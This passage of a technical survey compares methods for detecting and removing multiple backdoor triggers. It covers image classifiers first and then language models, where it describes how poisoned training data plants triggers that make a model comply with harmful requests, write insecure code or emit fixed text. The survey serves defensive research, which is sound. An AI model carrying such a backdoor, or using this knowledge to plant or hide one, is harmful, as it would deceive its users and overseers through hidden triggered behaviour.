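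Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean classifiers across five tasks, including restaurant reviews, hate speech and news. The triggers were phrases of one to four words. T-Miner flagged all the backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged three clean ones, all for restaurant reviews, where phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect" acted much like triggers. It usually recovered only part of the trigger, and never all four words of a four-word phrase.

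Azizi and colleagues also planted ten three-word trigger phrases, all leading to the same label, in each of 50 classifiers. They thought this might defeat T-Miner's last step, because ten triggers could form their own cluster and no longer look like outliers. T-Miner still flagged all 50 classifiers, though it missed one when run without the alternative words. The experiment tests several distinct triggers, but only for detection, because the paper does not report how many of the ten phrases T-Miner recovered.

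T-Miner is less reliable when the triggers are words that appear often in the training data. In a test with such triggers, it missed 25 of 150 backdoored models. In 63 of the 125 it flagged, it had detected an ordinary weakness and found none of the trigger words. It also flagged 16 of 40 clean spam filters, which were easy to fool with random changes.

The search takes about 14 minutes per model, after about an hour of one-off preparation for each vocabulary. But each search covers only one pair of classes, and the classifiers had at most four classes. At that rate, searching all 45 pairs in a ten-class model would take more than ten hours.

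### Isolate Trigger

A search for a trigger that leads to a particular label may instead find the natural features of that class. On face-recognition models, for example, Neural Cleanse tends to produce parts of the target person's face. Isolate Trigger, Sun and colleagues' detector, is meant to avoid this by pushing each image away from its own class without choosing a new one. It trains a small generator to produce the change that strengthens the image's current label, then subtracts that change. A backdoored model should then tend to assign the image the target label.

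The first stage of Isolate Trigger, called Steps, counts where the images of each class end up and splits these destinations into frequent and infrequent groups. It treats the frequent ones as suspicious. It does not need a separate search for each label.

The second stage narrows down where the trigger is. The defender trains a small clean model on the available clean images, changes the input slightly, and measures how much more the suspect model reacts than the clean one. Sun and colleagues expect natural features to cause the strongest reactions, noise the weakest, and the trigger those in between, so the search uses only the places with middling reactions. They expect this order because they assume the attacker added the backdoor in a short round of extra training, which gave the network less time to learn the trigger than the natural features. The order might not hold for a backdoor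 that was present from the start of training.

They tested Isolate Trigger on three multi-trigger attacks:

| Model | Triggers and labels | Share of target labels found | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two squares, one label each | 99% | 0.04% |
| MNIST | four triggers at once | 86% | below 0.1% |
| Faces | coloured squares, a checkerboard, waves and a smile, with five labels in all | 89% | below 3% |

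In the face model, each of the four triggers had its own target label, and all four also sent images of a few classes to a shared fifth label. These triggers are among the most varied used to test a detector of this kind. Sun and colleagues also report 98.8% accuracy for the face model, but this means little because a detector that flagged nothing would be 94% accurate, since only five of the model's 83 labels are targets.

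More seriously, the Isolate Trigger paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. In clean models, Isolate Trigger found patterns that forced one label on 81% of digits, 74% of traffic signs and 90% of faces. The paper calls these patterns natural backdoors and reasonably recommends repairing them, but because the method finds them in clean models too, finding one is poor evidence of tampering.

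### Reruns of the older detectors

Sun and colleagues also reran GangSweep, Neural Cleanse and MESA, the last two with later improvements. The table gives the share of target labels that each method found:

| Attack | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA | Isolate Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one square | 99% | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| MNIST, waves over the whole image | 78% | 11% | 50% | 99% |
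| MNIST, two triggers with two labels | 78% | 89% | 88% | 99% |
| GTSRB, one square | 80% | 70% | 19% | 98% |
| GTSRB, waves over the whole image | 81% | 10% | 19% | 83% |
| Faces, square placed over facial features | 56% | 95% | 50% | 99% |
| Faces, smile | 62% | 72% | 60% | 99% |

As in its developers' own tests, GangSweep did much better than Neural Cleanse on large triggers, though it scored 78% for wave triggers on MNIST while misjudging almost half the labels. It found the fewest target labels in the two-trigger models, but the patterns it recovered worked 99% of the time, compared with 69% for Neural Cleanse and 13% for MESA. The two triggers had different target labels, so this test does not show whether GangSweep can recover several triggers for one label, as its developers claim.

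MESA did so much worse in Sun and colleagues' tests than in its own paper that the settings may partly explain the gap. MESA depends on a good guess of the trigger's size and was not built for anything like a wave across the whole image, but neither limitation obviously explains its score of 38% on a plain square. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so a rerun by someone with no detector of their own would be stronger evidence.

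Such choices probably affect the timings less. Per image, MESA took 16 seconds on MNIST and 55 minutes on the face model, GangSweep took 1.4 and 57 seconds, and Steps took 0.14 and 0.53 seconds. The second stage of Isolate Trigger took nine minutes per image on the face model and is practical only after Steps has narrowed the search.

### How the detectors compare

In this table, "not tested" means that neither the method's developers nor Sun and colleagues report such a test.

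| Method | What the defender needs besides the model | Cost as labels increase | Several triggers, one label | Several target labels | Input-specific triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | clean images | one search per label | flags the label, but finds one trigger per search | fails when too many labels are targets (more than 8 of 43 on GTSRB) | missed |
| GangSweep | clean images | one generator per label | found up to four white squares | found 78% of labels with two triggers | not tested |
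| MESA | clean images and the trigger's size | one generator per label, then several for each flagged label | not tested | found 88% of labels with two triggers | not tested |
| DeepInspect | nothing | one generator for all labels | not tested | one trigger only: detected with 3 or 5 targets of 10, missed with 7 | not tested |
| T-Miner | the vocabulary | one generator per pair of labels | flagged 50 of 50 models with ten phrases each | not tested | not tested |
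| Isolate Trigger | clean images | one first-stage search per image, whatever the number of labels | tested only for a few source classes | found 86% to 99% of labels with two to four triggers | not tested |

MESA and DeepInspect are unlikely to do much better in the last column without a redesign. Their generators don't take the image as input, so they cannot learn a pattern that depends on it. GangSweep's generator does, but its persistence test is still an obstacle. Isolate Trigger has the best chance of improving because its first stage handles each image separately and does not require one pattern to work on all of them. It also counts destinations separately for each class, which might suit all-to-all backdoors.

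## Removing several backdoors from an image classifier

A defender who cannot simply discard a suspect model has five main ways to make it safer:

| Option | What the defender does | Does the defender need a trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains the model further on clean images | no |
| Pruning | switches off suspicious neurons | no |
| Distillation | trains the model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself | no |
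| Unlearning | retrains on triggered images with correct labels | yes, usually a reconstructed one |
| Filtering | leaves the weights alone and cleans inputs or internal signals during use | depends on the filter |

Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation look well suited to a model with an unknown number of triggers, because the defender doesn't have to find any of them. Unlearning removes only the triggers that a search recovers and any others similar enough to be disabled along with them. For example, GangSweep's repair disabled up to four white-square triggers.

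(A defender who also has the training data can do more. BaDLoss, a defence by Alex and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples by how their loss changes during training. Against several simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10 it left an average ASR of 7.98%, compared with 63.44% for the other defences they tested.)

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean set. Clean images contain no triggers, so the loss doesn't penalise the backdoors directly. A backdoor weakens only if training happens to change the weights it relies on, so fine-tuning may weaken one trigger's backdoor but not another's.

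Fine-tuning can weaken some backdoors much more than others. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks, each with one backdoor, on 500 clean images. At the lower of two learning rates, the attack success rate fell to 0.40% for SIG, the striped pattern, but only to 47.17% for Blend, the faint overlay. If both triggers had been in one model, a defender who knew only about SIG might have thought the model was clean.

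Fine-pruning removes neurons before fine-tuning. The defender runs clean images through the model, records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, and removes the least active ones until clean accuracy drops noticeably. A neuron that serves only the backdoor should be mostly inactive on clean images, so it should be among the first removed.

Suppose one trigger relies on a neuron with an average activity of 0.01 on clean images, and another relies on a neuron with an average of 0.6 that also helps to recognise wheels. Pruning removes the first neuron almost immediately. To reach the second, it would have to remove many neurons that the ordinary task needs, so the accuracy check stops it before it gets there.

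Something like this may have happened in the tests that Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022) report in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*. Their CIFAR-10 model had seven triggers, each with its own target label. Each trigger was a square of random colours that could appear anywhere in the image. As they pruned neurons, clean accuracy and ASR both stayed high until almost none were left, then fell together. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, an expanded, anonymous version of the paper, says that fine-pruning fails when a trigger's features overlap with those of clean images, or when the defender has too few images to separate them.

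### Neural attention distillation

NAD, which worked against RobNet but not against ATTEQ-NN, uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. The original model, the student, then trains on the clean images, with a penalty when it responds to different parts of an image than the teacher does.

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, each of which shows where in the image a certain feature appears. If $F_c$ is the grid for channel $c$, the attention map adds up the squared values at each position:

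$$A=\sum_c F_c^2$$

The map is large wherever the layer responds strongly. NAD scales the two networks' maps to the same overall size and penalises the distance between them at several layers:

$$\sum_{l}\left\lVert \frac{A_l^{\text{student}}}{\lVert A_l^{\text{student}}\rVert_2}-\frac{A_l^{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert A_l^{\text{teacher}}\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

This should help if fine-tuning has made the teacher less responsive to the trigger. But if fine-tuning weakened the teacher's response to one trigger and not another, distillation is unlikely to remove the second backdoor from the student. The method also compares the two networks' maps only on clean images, where a backdoor may barely affect the maps.

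On the model with seven triggers, NAD lowered the ASR from 100% to 55.09% and clean accuracy from 94.39% to 90.01%. Harikumar and colleagues also found that only 47.7% of triggered images were classified correctly after NAD.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Fine-pruning waits for neurons to reveal themselves by being quiet. ANP provokes them. A neuron computes its output $h$ from the previous layer's values $h'$, its weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Wu and Wang changed the weights and constants slightly,

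$$h=\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w^{\top}h'+(1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the layer's nonlinear function, and searched for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down more easily than a clean one, and most of their errors went to the target label even though no image had a trigger. The likely reason is that a backdoor neuron sits close to zero on clean images, and a small push can switch it on.

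ANP therefore looks for neurons that make the network vulnerable to such pushes. It gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the second favours masks that keep it accurate even under the worst push. The defender then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to mask, compared with 11 million weights, so 500 images can be enough.

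With one backdoor per network, ANP did very well. These are results over six attacks, all with 500 clean images:

| Method | Mean ASR left | Highest ASR left | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 47.17% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 10.20% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 65.39% | 2.0 points |
| ANP | 1.2% | 3.98% | 1.5 points |

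Several triggers might cause trouble for ANP because it searches for the worst perturbation of the neurons. If all the triggers share a target label, exciting any of their neurons raises the same score, so one perturbation can expose them all. If they have different target labels, their neurons raise competing scores, and the search may settle on the backdoor that is easiest to activate. ANP repeats the search at every step, so it can find the others once the masks have suppressed that one, but this isn't guaranteed.

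Results also depend on the settings. Against the Blend attack, searching for the worst-case perturbation with ten steps instead of one raised the remaining ASR from 0.46% to 31.34%, because too many neurons then looked suspicious. Wu and Wang suggest choosing settings on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing them. That worked for the single triggers they tested, but ten dissimilar triggers in one model may need different settings.

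### Ten triggers and 500 clean images

Li and colleagues tested removal on CIFAR-10 networks with all ten of their triggers, at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Besides the methods above, they included the Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM), which they describe as a non-invasive defence that exploits the way triggers interact. Each cell gives the mean ASR over the ten triggers after the repair, with the most successful trigger in brackets:

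| Method | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-random | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.21% (100%) | 82.45% (89.66%) | 88.33% (100%) | |
| Fine-tuning | 79.85% (99.12%) | 70.31% (81.11%) | 86.28% (100%) | 1.6 to 2.6 points |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09% (97.10%) | 64.26% (83.31%) | 80.07% (99.11%) | 5.8 to 11.0 points |
| NAD | 30.79% (68.41%) | 53.54% (84.22%) | 62.88% (99.11%) | 6.0 to 8.5 points |
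| ANP | 9.74% (42.86%) | 67.54% (91.00%) | 79.12% (100%) | 6.8 to 8.7 points |
| ABM | 23.67% (34.41%) | 49.30% (58.22%) | 68.05% (87.50%) | 3.8 to 4.5 points |

The figures in brackets matter more than the means, because an attacker who planted ten triggers needs only one that still works. ANP has by far the best mean for all-to-one models, but SIG still succeeded 42.86% of the time. ABM had the best bracketed figures under all three kinds of labelling, and it reduced accuracy less than any other method except fine-tuning. Even so, every trigger still had an ASR of at least 15%.

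Li and colleagues' results support the claim that no method eliminated all ten triggers. They contradict the paper's stronger claim that no method fully eliminated any of them. In the all-to-one model, ANP reduced OnePixel to 0.00%, BadNets and Smooth to 1.10%, and Trojan to 2.20%.

The all-to-random model gives the clearest example of a repair that misses a second trigger. ANP cut the attack success rate of WaNet, which warps the image, from 100% to 3.04%. The rate for Dynamic, which uses a network to generate a pattern for each image, stayed at 100%. A defender who tested the repaired model only with WaNet would have accepted it.

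ANP even made some triggers stronger. In the all-to-random model, the success rate of Adv, the altered checkerboard, rose from 39.41% to 83.55%, and that of BadNets rose from 55.68% to 65.53%. This is odd because the two rates added up to about 95% before pruning, as if the network could not tell the triggers apart. After pruning they add up to 149%, which is possible only if the network can distinguish them at least some of the time. Perhaps pruning removed neurons that had blurred the two patterns together, or perhaps one of the figures is wrong.

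Single entries are also unreliable because of apparent errors in the reported results. For four consecutive triggers out of ten, NAD's all-to-random results match those of fine-pruning to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Some of the printed means for fine-tuning and ABM also differ by about two points from the means of the individual results. Neither problem is big enough to change the main pattern.

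The cause of that pattern is less clear. Li and colleagues think that several triggers keep fine-tuning from forgetting the backdoor and make neuron activity too inconsistent for fine-pruning, but they did not test either idea. All-to-all labels alone do not defeat ANP, since Wu and Wang used it to cut the attack success rate of a single all-to-all backdoor, the input-aware attack, from 92.88% to 0.86%. Most of the all-to-one results suggest that ten triggers alone do not defeat it either, so the combination may be responsible. The settings could also explain the failure, because ANP lowered clean accuracy by 6.8 points or more here and by only 1.5 on average in Wu and Wang's tests. Running ANP on single-trigger all-to-all models in the same setup would help settle this.

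Fine-tuning may have done poorly partly because Li and colleagues applied it gently. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.6 points, less than even the milder version did in Wu and Wang's experiments. Li and colleagues say they adjusted every method's settings carefully, but a defender willing to lose seven points of clean accuracy might remove more.

### Unlearning followed by a second method

In a more hopeful preliminary result, Li and colleagues report that combining "backdoor unlearning" with fine-tuning, ANP, or a method abbreviated ABL left an ASR of 3% or less and clean accuracy above 90%.

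They give no table for this result, so it isn't clear whether 3% is a mean or holds for every trigger. They also don't give the number of triggers or the labelling. A combination that works on all-to-one models would be useful, but ANP alone already does fairly well on those. Nor do they explain what the model unlearns. They may have retrained it on known or reconstructed triggers, or made it unlearn its ordinary task to expose the backdoor, as in their RNP method. If ABL stands for Anti-Backdoor Learning, an existing method, it works during training and can't help someone who has only the finished model.

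In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) later reran the three combinations on four kinds of CIFAR-10 network with two to eight triggers. Mean ASR was 3.20% to 4.35% after unlearning plus fine-tuning, 1.90% to 3.01% after unlearning plus ANP, and 2.00% to 2.87% after unlearning plus ABL, which is close to the original claim. But all the triggers shared one target label, and the defender had images that carried them. The combinations therefore seem to work against known triggers with a common target, but the harder case remains open.

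### Finding triggers when most labels are targets

A defender without triggered images has to reconstruct the triggers before unlearning them. Neural Cleanse can fail to flag the right labels when many labels are targets, because it compares labels with one another. Multi-Target Defense (MTD), a detector by Harikumar and colleagues, instead compares each label with a fixed standard. For each label and each image in a clean set, it computes a small patch that makes the model give the image that label, then pastes the patch on images from another set. A patch for an ordinary label tends to work only on the image it was computed for, but a patch that resembles a planted trigger works on almost all the images.

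MTD measures this with the entropy of the labels that the model gives to the second set. Suppose a trigger works on a share $1-\delta$ of the images and the rest spread evenly over the other $C-1$ labels. The entropy is then

$$H=-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)-\delta\log_2\frac{\delta}{C-1}$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and ten labels, the threshold is 0.79 bits, whereas ten equally common labels would give 3.32 bits. MTD flags a label if any of its patches scores below the threshold. Because MTD starts separately from many images, it could in principle recover several triggers for one label, but the tests had only one trigger per label.

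MTD separated clean from backdoored models perfectly on four datasets, though with only one clean and two backdoored models for each. It was much less good at picking out the target labels. The next table gives its F1 score, which is high only if most flagged labels are targets and most targets are flagged. The last column is the score that a defender would get by flagging every label without running any test:

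| Dataset | Target labels | MTD, 4×4 triggers | MTD, 8×8 triggers | Flagging every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB | 30 of 43 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| YouTube faces | 384 of 1,283 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On traffic signs and faces, MTD was no better than flagging every label. According to the label lists in *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, MTD flagged 42 of the 43 GTSRB labels with the smaller triggers, including all 13 that were not targets. The only label it missed was a target. The paper attributes some of these false alarms to similarity between classes. A trigger for "speed limit 30" can also push images close to "speed limit 20", so a patch for "speed limit 20" transfers well too.

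When repairing a model, flagging too many labels is better than flagging too few. Repairing every label worked in the Neural Cleanse experiments on GTSRB, so a defender could use MTD only to decide whether a model is suspect, and then repair every label. Harikumar and colleagues did not try to unlearn the patches that MTD recovered, so it is unknown how well this would work.

MTD cannot be expected to find a trigger that works on only some images. LOTUS divides classes to make such triggers, although *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* argues that an attacker could hardly divide a real class in this way. In that paper's test, a trigger trained on darkened stop signs still worked on 78% of brighter ones, but even 78% could be too low for a threshold that assumes 90%. Both versions of the work also exclude input-aware triggers, on the grounds that they are too fragile to be a serious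 threat when a camera sees an object from changing angles.

### Filtering the network's internal signals

Chatterjee and colleagues subtract the backdoor's effect at the last convolutional layer while the model is running, instead of changing the weights. Before deployment, the defender records the layer's average output on clean images and its output on each image with a planted trigger. The defender then subtracts the clean average from each triggered output and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the differences.

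Let the columns of $V_k$ be the $k$ strongest directions. For each new input, the filter replaces the layer's output $h$ with

$$h'=h-\gamma V_kV_k^{\top}h$$

The product $V_kV_k^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along those directions, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of that part to remove. For example, with a single direction $(1,0)$, an output of $(10,3)$ and the chosen $\gamma$ of 0.78, the filtered output is $(2.2,3)$.

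Chatterjee and colleagues chose 18 directions for a ResNet-18 with four triggers. The attack success rate was 50.25% with one direction, 1.92% with ten and 1.15% with 18. Using more than 18 brought no further gain, and with 100 directions clean accuracy fell to 57%. They say 18 are needed because the effect of several triggers spreads over several directions. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the measurement with a single trigger. Each difference also compares one image with an average, so some of the directions probably reflect what the images show rather than the triggers.

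The filter lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.2–99.8% to 0.88–3.99%, with a mean of 2.07%, across six kinds of network and two to eight triggers. Clean accuracy fell by 1.24 points on average. The filter takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per input. Its advantage over unlearning plus ANP was small, at most 0.64 points of ASR on the four networks used for the comparison.

The filter requires images with the attacker's triggers on them, which the recipient of a suspect model normally lacks. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. To relax it, they computed the directions from four trigger types and tested the filter on four others, which left an ASR of 2.14%. This is encouraging, but all the triggers led to the same label, so the filter may mainly have removed a common signal for that label. Triggers with different labels may not share a signal,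 and they ran no all-to-all or all-to-random tests. A defender could perhaps use patterns from trigger inversion in place of real triggers, but they did not test that either.

Filtering lowered clean accuracy most in the vision transformers. In the smaller of the two, clean accuracy averaged about 88% after filtering at the highest poisoning rate, compared with an average of 97.69% before filtering. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that an attacker could spread a backdoor over more than 18 directions.

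Some of the set-up is puzzling. Each trigger poisoned up to 10% of the training images, and at that maximum rate eight triggers would have poisoned 80% of them, whereas Li and colleagues' ten triggers poisoned 10% in total. With four triggers at a 5% rate, the filtered ResNet-18 is 94.04% accurate on validation images but 98.37% accurate on test images. The accuracy figures are less reliable without an explanation for that gap.

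### Cleaning the image before the model sees it

Filters can also work on the input. According to *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, STRIP, which blends each image with others, missed 99.40% of the triggered images on the CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers. Using a heatmap to find the region that most influenced the model, and blending only that region, reduced the misses to 30.35%.

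TRIM, the filter by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, repaints suspicious regions of an image and needs only the model's predictions. It divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool, and ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image. It fills the repainted regions using neighbouring pixels in small images and an image generator in large ones.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on a CIFAR-10 model with two separate triggers in the same image. The attack success rate fell from 91.56% to 3.45%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.73% to 84.13%. This is better than expected if each trigger could force the label alone, because TRIM should miss that case. They don't say whether each trigger worked alone. If the model needed both, removing either one would have been enough, and the test would have been much easier.

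TRIM's memory may also have helped. It stores a description of every region TRIM has assessed, and TRIM reuses the result when it meets a similar region. Once TRIM has identified a dominant trigger in one image, it can detect the same trigger in later images and search for weaker ones beside it. But if two triggers mask each other from the start, TRIM never identifies the dominant one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation.

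TRIM worked about as well against all-to-all backdoors as against all-to-one backdoors, reducing the mean ASR over three all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 from 88.07% to 4.56%. This makes sense because TRIM relies only on whether a prediction changes, not on which label the backdoor produces. But each of these models had only one trigger, so the results are not directly comparable with those for the all-to-all model on which ANP failed.

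The input-aware attack was the hardest for TRIM, which left an ASR of 16.34%. A pattern that differs in every image rarely matches anything in the memory and is hard to isolate in one region. Triggers that cover the whole image could be even harder to remove because of the size limit. The main tests used patches of only three by three pixels. At least five of Li and colleagues' ten triggers, including the warp, the stripes and the photo filter, change all or most of the image. TRIM's developers did not test it on a model that contained them.

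The filter also leaves the backdoor in the model, so every input has to pass through TRIM. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about six points on average over five attacks. Repainting a region with the image generator takes about six seconds on a powerful graphics card, whereas the simpler method takes 0.02 seconds. The memory reduces this work over time, and after 1,000 CIFAR-10 images only about a tenth of the regions still needed repainting.

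## Removing unknown triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can search an image classifier for triggers one label at a time because the labels form a short, fixed list. In a language model that writes free text, the attacker's goal is a behaviour, such as answering dangerous requests, writing insecure code or insulting the user, and there are too many possible behaviours to search for each one separately. The trigger itself can be a word, a phrase, a literary style or a kind of sentence structure.

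The attack success rate (ASR) has to be defined separately for each backdoor, because backdoors can make a language model misbehave in many ways. If the trigger is meant to make the model switch to French, ASR is the share of triggered prompts that get a French answer. If it is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, ASR is the share of those requests that the model doesn't refuse. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, argue that this variety makes backdoors harder to identify and remove than in image classifiers, and that existing defences work inconsistently across models and attacks.

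Attackers usually plant these backdoors by poisoning the text used to train a model, either in the large pretraining dataset or in the smaller datasets used later for fine-tuning. The model may then respond to more than the exact trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, a model poisoned with the phrase "James Bond" also responded to "James" alone, with an attack success rate of 42.73%. Adding two trigger phrases that the model represents similarly raised this to 70.90%, while adding two less similar ones left it nearly unchanged at 43.00%. Similar triggers therefore seem to share something inside the model, which the newest removal methods aim to exploit.

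### If the defender can find the trigger

Some defenders may be able to use a more direct method. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack can be used without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Where the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

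*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that generate text by filling in hidden words instead of working from left to right. Its tool, UNMASK, identifies the trigger, and retraining guided by that trigger cut the mean ASR from 95% to 1%. An attacker can try to hide the trigger's effect on the model's initial predictions, but in one test this lowered the backdoor's ASR from 82% to 6%.

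Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee that the backdoor can be fully removed. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) warns against only training a text classifier to avoid the attacker's label. If there are two labels, training the classifier not to label triggered reviews "positive" teaches it to label them "negative", so the trigger may end up forcing that label instead. The attack success rate for the original label would then be zero, but the model would still have a backdoor. The paper's method instead trains the model to give the same prediction with and without the trigger.

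Kim and colleagues edit the weights directly. They found that a single direction in the model's internal activations accounts for most of a backdoor's effect, much like the directions that the spectral filter subtracts in image classifiers. But this direction overlaps with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and removing it alone made the model comply with such requests more often. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore preserves four refusal directions while removing the backdoor.

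### Small models that absorb the triggers

An earlier approach requires the poisoned training data but not knowledge of the trigger. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024) presents Nested Product of Experts (NPoE), which trains a main classifier alongside several small "trigger-only" models. Because triggers are easy to learn, the small models are meant to learn them and leave the real task to the main model. The defender discards the small models after training.

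If $b_j$ is the prediction of small model $j$, $g_j$ the weight that a gating network gives it for the current text, and $r$ the main model's prediction, the combined prediction during training is

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\log r+\beta q\big),\qquad q=\sum_j g_j\log b_j$$

Suppose there are two labels, $\beta$ is 1, and the main model gives each label 50% on a poisoned review. If it were trained alone, the gradient on its score for the attacker's label would have size 0.5, which is 1 minus the probability it gives that label. If the small models already give that label 99%, the combined prediction is 99% and the gradient shrinks to 0.01, so training does little to teach the main model the trigger.

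Graf and colleagues tested NPoE on BERT, a language model they used as a classifier, with three tasks: sentiment in film reviews, offensive posts and types of question. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence and a sentence structure, with a literary style as an optional fourth. DPoE is an older version with only one trigger-only model. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label anyway:

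| Task and number of trigger types | No defence | DPoE | NPoE | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 | 94.8% | 34.6% | 26.0% | 17.5% |
| Offensive posts, 3 | 98.7% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Questions, 3 | 100% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Film reviews, 4 | 90.0% | 53.7% | 44.7% | 16.8% |
| Offensive posts, 4 | 90.8% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 1.0% |
| Questions, 4 | 86.2% | 85.2% | 10.8% | 6.4% |

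NPoE did well against three types of trigger, but much less well on two of the tasks once style triggers were included. The attack success rate is an average over the triggers, weighted by their share of the poison, and on offensive posts it was still 43.6%. Style made up a third of the poison, so even a style trigger that always worked would account for only 33 points of that, and at least one other trigger must have survived too. CUBE, a defence that clusters the training examples and discards suspicious ones, left a success rate of only 9.6% on the same task.

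NPoE also relies on the defender making a good guess about the kinds of trigger. Before the main training, the defender teaches each small model to recognise one kind, using invented examples. Without this step, the ASR on questions with three kinds of trigger rose from 11.3% to 76.8%, although it fell slightly on film reviews. Someone who receives a finished model cannot use NPoE.

### Unlearning one backdoor weakens others

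Two studies from June 2026 address the problem of removing unknown triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model to ignore one trigger also weakens backdoors that the training does not target. The study used six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon (French-English) families.

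Each model had up to eight backdoors, in four classes. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two forced upper or lower case. Every trigger was three uncommon words in sequence.

To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues continued training the model on ordinary web text, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the passages. The original text followed the trigger, so the model learned to carry on as if the trigger weren't there. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors' attack success rate (ASR) unchanged, so ordinary forgetting can't explain any drop in the other runs.

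In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. Most of these effects worked in both directions. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the case backdoors.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average ASR stayed near 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other classes, and removing one of the two fixed-sentence backdoors did not reliably remove the other. However, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but they did not test this.

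The tests on the Gaperon models come closest to a real defence, because the models' developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the remaining backdoors later. In the larger model, removing the lower-case backdoor they had added also reduced the ASR of the French and German ones. So adding a backdoor to a finished model and then removing it can help weaken an older one, at least when the two are suitably related.

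To explain which backdoors weaken together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed every attention head and every other main component of the network. Let $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in component $\ell$ after removing backdoor $b$, measured on text that contains $b$'s trigger. Let $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the change on the same text after removing a different backdoor, $b'$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

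$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\big|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Suppose removing French directly changes three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Another removal that changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 has a CASD of 0.2, and one that changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.4 has a CASD of 0.8. The hypothesis is that the removal with the smaller CASD weakens French more.

The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The ASR usually stayed high until CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

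These correlations probably overstate how well CASD explains the transfer. They include many steps from the same training runs, and in a successful run both numbers fall as training proceeds. The result also depends on how one measures the change in each component. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.904 in the main analysis, which used the angle between the old and new activations, but 0.725 with straight-line distance. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still look identical.

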